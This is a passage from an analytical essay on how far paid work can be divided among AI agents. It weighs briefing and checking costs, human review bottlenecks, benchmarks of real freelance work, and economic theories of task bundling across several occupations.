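When the figure is below 1, the lead would do better to keep the work. Ten-minute subtasks are not worth delegating if each adds half an hour of overhead, but are well worth it if the overhead is one minute. Sumner's rulebook for translating Bun reduced the work of briefing because one document served 1,448 files, and Lean reduces the work of checking formalised proofs. A lead can also hand some of the briefing and merging to sub-leads, as Cursor's planners do, but this adds another layer of handoffs.

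The test measures time, not quality, but missing context still affects the result by causing rework. Suppose a third of the results come back wrong because the brief left something out, and each failure needs a new brief and another check. The lead then averages one and a half rounds of briefing and checking per subtask, which lowers the ceiling in the first example from 4 to 2.7.

### When people do the checking

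In many firms, the lead who briefs the agents and checks their work is a person. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou describes running a company with between five and twenty agents working at once on tasks such as drafting marketing copy, preparing sales calls and working through a personnel policy. Each agent finishes in a couple of minutes and then needs a decision. Danjou can handle around half a dozen agents on a good day, but with more than that starts approving sales emails without really reading them.

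Researchers who studied how many drones one operator can fly had a formula for this in 2004, which Danjou borrows:

number of agents = time an agent works usefully alone / time it needs from a person

If an agent works for two hours and then needs half an hour of attention, the ratio of working time to attention is 4, the same as in the briefing test. The ratio falls to 2 if the agent returns every two minutes with a question that takes a minute to answer.

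Faster agents don't speed up a team once its human lead is the limit. If the workers in the first example become twice as fast, each subtask takes one hour instead of two, and a single agent finishes the whole job in 20 hours instead of 40. A team whose human lead spends half an hour on each subtask still needs 10 hours, so splitting the job now makes it 2 times faster instead of 4.

Firms can get round this by checking less. A manager who reads one claim decision in ten cuts the reviewing time by 90 per cent but lets some mistakes through. That may be fine for small refunds but not for drug doses. Automatic checks would be better, but they don't yet exist for much freelance work. Scale Labs says current automated systems can't evaluate the varied files in the Remote Labor Index.

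### Offshoring, freelancing and teamwork ratings

Researchers have measured several things that resemble separability, the best known of which is offshorability. The economists Alan Blinder and Alan Krueger estimated that people abroad could do about a quarter of American jobs. But offshorability mostly depends on whether work needs someone on site, so their estimate could be higher or lower than the share of work that can be split. An offshored job usually moves whole. A programmer in another country who spends two years debugging one system builds up the same context that a local programmer would, and the debugging is no easier to divide. Hotel cleaners have to be on site, but twenty of them can clean twenty rooms each without talking to one another.

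Freelance work looks more promising, because a client has to describe it to a stranger. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) is a study of job postings on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Researchers from OpenAI and Upwork sorted the work in each posting into more than 400 standard tasks. AI-related postings included slightly more tasks than other postings, and more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before. Their fixed budgets were also about 52 per cent higher, after allowing for the type of work and the month. If AI had mainly made projects easier to split up, each AI-related posting might have included less work.

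These postings may come from clients with bigger projects. Chin and colleagues also note that their data don't represent the whole labour market. The larger problem is that work reaches Upwork only after somebody has found a way to separate it from the rest of the business. The amount of such work is at best a lower bound on how much work can be done outside a firm, and one can't tell from a posting how much the client and the freelancer talked afterwards.

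O*NET rates activities such as coaching, consulting and guiding subordinates, but *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) notes that the ratings apply to whole occupations. They can't separate a nurse's paperwork from the handover at the end of a shift. A high teamwork rating is also ambiguous, because it could describe surgeons who adjust to each other second by second or salespeople who mostly work alone and add up their figures on Friday.

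Many measures of how exposed jobs are to AI have a related weakness because they treat each task in O*NET's lists as independent. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) argues that this makes the measures inaccurate about which jobs are at risk.

Rating individual tasks would help, but the raters have to know what each task involves. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) scores the tasks in AI studies for interdependence and for how much context they need. It scores one study's general knowledge work (emails, documents and meetings) zero on both. The label "emails" covers many messages that need almost no context, but also some that need a lot, such as a reply to a supplier in the third month of a dispute.

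### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Benchmarks made from real paid work seem more relevant to the question. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), built for OpenAI, uses the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects. A project counts as automated if the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's.

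Scores on the Remote Labor Index are rising quickly. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of its freelance projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent.) Anthropic has since released newer models, so the figure is probably higher now.

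*Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 has an Elo rating of 1861 on GDPval-AA v2, a test based on GDPval. That is more than 100 points above Fable 5. An Elo lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. The rating therefore ranks the models but doesn't measure what share of the work they can do.

Even a perfect score on either benchmark wouldn't show how much work can be divided, because people had already divided the work into self-contained tasks. Each project in the Remote Labor Index comes with a written brief and all the files it needs. Its designers excluded work that requires direct contact with the client, and kept 240 of 550 candidate projects after checking them for completeness, among other things. In the terms of the briefing test, the benchmark measures what happens after the briefing, but not how large b was. Patwardhan and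 colleagues found that models do better on GDPval when they get more context, so b matters. A low score wouldn't show how much work can be divided either, since an agent may have everything it needs and still make a poor 3D model.

Similarly, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in these tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole profession. They still expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness.

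Other benchmarks mostly share this gap. *Harder Than the Task* examined 522 prominent ones for six conditions of work in organisations, such as needing someone's approval or depending on others' work. Only 23 per cent were described as including any of these conditions, and only four included knowledge that colleagues hold. These numbers are approximate because a language model classified the benchmarks from their papers.

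A more informative test would make the agent find its own context. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried this in *We tried to automate Epoch*, using tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. When Anson Ho tried to hand over his own work in February, AI failed every task. Agents that can gather their own context need much less briefing, so this may be the most encouraging result for Ho and Denain's side. But it comes from one small research institute, whose tasks may be unusually well documented.

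### Why tasks stay together in one job

Economists have long asked why one person does several tasks instead of passing each to a specialist. Becker and Murphy (1992) argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that coordination costs usually limit the division of labour more than the size of the market does. Workers get better at their tasks when they specialise, but coordination costs rise as the team grows. The best team size is the one at which the gain from adding another specialist equals the added coordination cost.

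As an example with invented numbers, suppose each worker in a team of n produces 10√n units of output but loses n units to coordination. Output per worker after this loss is highest in a team of 25, where it is 25 units, compared with 9 for someone working alone. In a team of 100, the loss equals the entire output. If the loss per worker is halved, the best team size rises to 100, and each worker produces 50 units after coordination.

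Becker and Murphy point out that most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to take the child to several doctors. Some do specialise in cancer or liver disease, where the extra knowledge is worth the trouble.

Agents change both how hard it is to coordinate a team and how much specialising helps. Copies of a model are easy to brief, as Trammell noted, which favours larger teams. But a copy that handles only tax questions doesn't become better at them than the other copies. People divide much of their work because nobody can learn everything, and agents have less need to do this.

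In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) study jobs made up of two tasks, one of which AI can do. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs little. For example, if a clerk types invoices and orders stationery, AI can take over the invoices and leave a smaller job. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so AI helps the worker but doesn't replace anyone.

In Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano gives radiology as his example of a strong bundle. Radiologists read scans, but they also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. Garicano says tasks can be held together because they need synchronising, because knowledge from one helps with another, or because a firm can measure only their joint result. The last reason has little to do with shared context. If one person sells software, another trains the customers,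 and the customers then cancel, the firm can't tell who was at fault. This is a good reason to give both tasks to one person, but a weaker reason to give them to one agent, because agents don't earn bonuses.

In the same talk, Garicano estimates that a few per cent of jobs are made of clean, checkable tasks, and he places most careers in a "messy middle". This is an expert's judgement about which jobs AI will take over, and he gives no count to support it. His grouping would also put a job in the middle because it includes physical work, even if several agents could easily share the thinking.

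Tasks can depend on each other without sharing any information. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. For example, someone organising a conference has to handle the venue, speakers, travel, catering and registration. If each is done 80 per cent as well as it could be, the conference as a whole reaches only 33 per cent. If a machine takes over three of the tasks and does them at 95 per cent, while the organiser's two stay at 80, the total rises to 55 per cent. But the organiser now has more time for those two, and if they also reach 95 per cent, the total is 77 per cent.

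Five agents could split the work of organising this conference, each with a short brief. But if one forgot to book the caterer, it would spoil the event for everyone, so a lead has to check every part, which raises m. If the quality of the whole is the product of the quality of its parts, twenty subtasks each done 98 per cent as well as possible give a result that is 67 per cent as good as possible.

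*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) looks at the order of the steps in a job. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does several consecutive steps, a person needs to check only the output of the last one.

Suppose a person takes 30 minutes to check AI's work, whether it covers one step or a chain of steps, and AI gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. If AI drafts the report, the person spends an average of 33 minutes checking it, because failed attempts have to be redone and checked again. The data scientist can do the analysis in 20 minutes, so handing it to AI as a separate step would be a mistake. But if AI does the analysis and the report as one chain, it succeeds 81 per cent of the time, and the person spends an average of 37 minutes checking. Including the analysis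 in the chain adds about 4 minutes of checking and saves the data scientist 20 minutes of work.

This is a reason to give long uninterrupted stretches of work to one agent, at least when people do the checking. Dividing the same stretch among five agents could require five checks. Usage data are consistent with the model. Demirer and colleagues found that AI does steps in consecutive runs far more often than would happen by chance, and that it is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they used a language model to generate it for occupations. The results also held for business processes, where practitioners had written down the order.

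*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) treats handing work over as extra work, because whoever receives it has to reconstruct what happened before. If a junior lawyer interviews a client and a partner then spends 40 minutes rereading the file, the partner may as well do a short interview in person. If AI reduces the rereading to five minutes, it makes sense for the junior to do the interview. Both jobs then change, even though AI has taken over neither lawyer's task. So more tasks can become worth splitting without AI getting any better at the tasks themselves.

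### The argument from firms

Firms seem to show that valuable work can be divided. A carmaker employs thousands of people, none of whom understands the whole car. Becker and Murphy observe that even a pencil takes the work of many firms, and that a typical worker in a rich economy knows a much smaller share of what is known there than a worker in a simple economy does. At most about 15 per cent of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, but by the time Becker and Murphy wrote, over 75 per cent of American doctors were. If people with so little knowledge in common can build cars and run hospitals, agents should be able to as well.

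The reply is that colleagues share years of context that no brief mentions. *Harder Than the Task* gives the example of a personnel officer who has to work out employees' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread over a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees, and they may conflict. Someone who was there for the merger knows whom to call.

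The existence of firms is weak evidence that much paid work is hard to split among agents that share little context. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because coordinating some activities through the market costs too much. If a one-page brief were enough for most work, companies could buy much more of it from strangers. But companies also employ people for other reasons, such as secrecy and control.

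Under the briefing test, both sides can be right about the same task. Suppose a one-hour subtask needs five minutes of checking. A colleague of three years might need a five-minute brief, which gives a ceiling of 6. A stranger might need an hour's explanation, which lowers the ceiling to 0.9, so the lead should do the work instead. If a firm runs smoothly on five-minute briefs, that is good evidence that its work can be divided among people who already know the firm, but poor evidence that it can be divided among newcomers.

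An agent falls somewhere in between. It can read three years of files in minutes, but it misses whatever colleagues never wrote down. Pathways AI suggests updating a model's weights every night with what it learned during the day, so that every copy starts work with a colleague's background. Nobody has shown that this works reliably. If it did, the argument from firms would apply to agents much more directly.

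Firms also restrict shared context on purpose. Few employees can read the payroll, and lawyers for one client can't see another's files. Much work evidently gets done under these restrictions, which supports Ho and Denain more than the size of firms does. But the restrictions usually apply between departments or clients, where there was the least context to share anyway.

### Five occupations

The table orders five kinds of work from easiest to hardest to divide among agents that share little context. The order is illustrative, and nobody has measured it.

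| Work | What divides | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims processing | Each claim comes with its own file, and the same written rules apply to all | Fraud that shows only when someone compares claims |
| Audit | Agents can match thousands of invoices and payments separately | Deciding what an odd result in one account means for the others |
| Litigation | Searching documents, looking up past cases, checking citations | The theory of the case, which decides what counts as relevant |
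| Product management | Summarising customer interviews, comparing competitors | Choosing what to build, when every choice uses up the same engineers' time |
| Nursing | Different patients, and some of the paperwork | Watching and treating one patient through a shift |

Claims processing comes first because every worker can work from the same rulebook and most decisions are quick to check. Audit has a similar rulebook, but the agents have to use each other's results. If one agent finds that a customer's invoices are fake, another may need to recheck stock that the company says it sold to that customer.

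In litigation, hundreds of agents could read a million emails in parallel, as long as they know what to look for. Suppose one email reveals that the other side knew about a defect in March. Every message from February may now matter, including thousands that agents already marked irrelevant. The reading can still be split up, but it has to happen in rounds, and a few people or agents have to keep track of the whole case. Contract work can be harder to split. *Harder Than the Task* mentions a lawyer who drafts a complex contract while still negotiating it with the client and the other side, so the instructions change during the drafting.

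Product management is mostly choosing between options that need the same budget and staff. In Ju's count, management occupations had the lowest share of tasks that people can do correctly without coordinating, at 32 per cent, compared with 52 per cent in the sciences.

Nursing ranks last in the table, although parts of it are simple. A nurse can't give a routine dose until a doctor has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it, but this order dependence requires only a short message at each step. It is harder to hand over what a nurse learns about a patient during a shift, such as how he looked an hour ago and whether he usually complains. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* groups nurses with store managers and factory managers, whose jobs fuse thinking with physical and social work. A ward with 30 patients still divides easily among several nurses, so nursing would rank higher if the unit were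 the ward instead of the patient.
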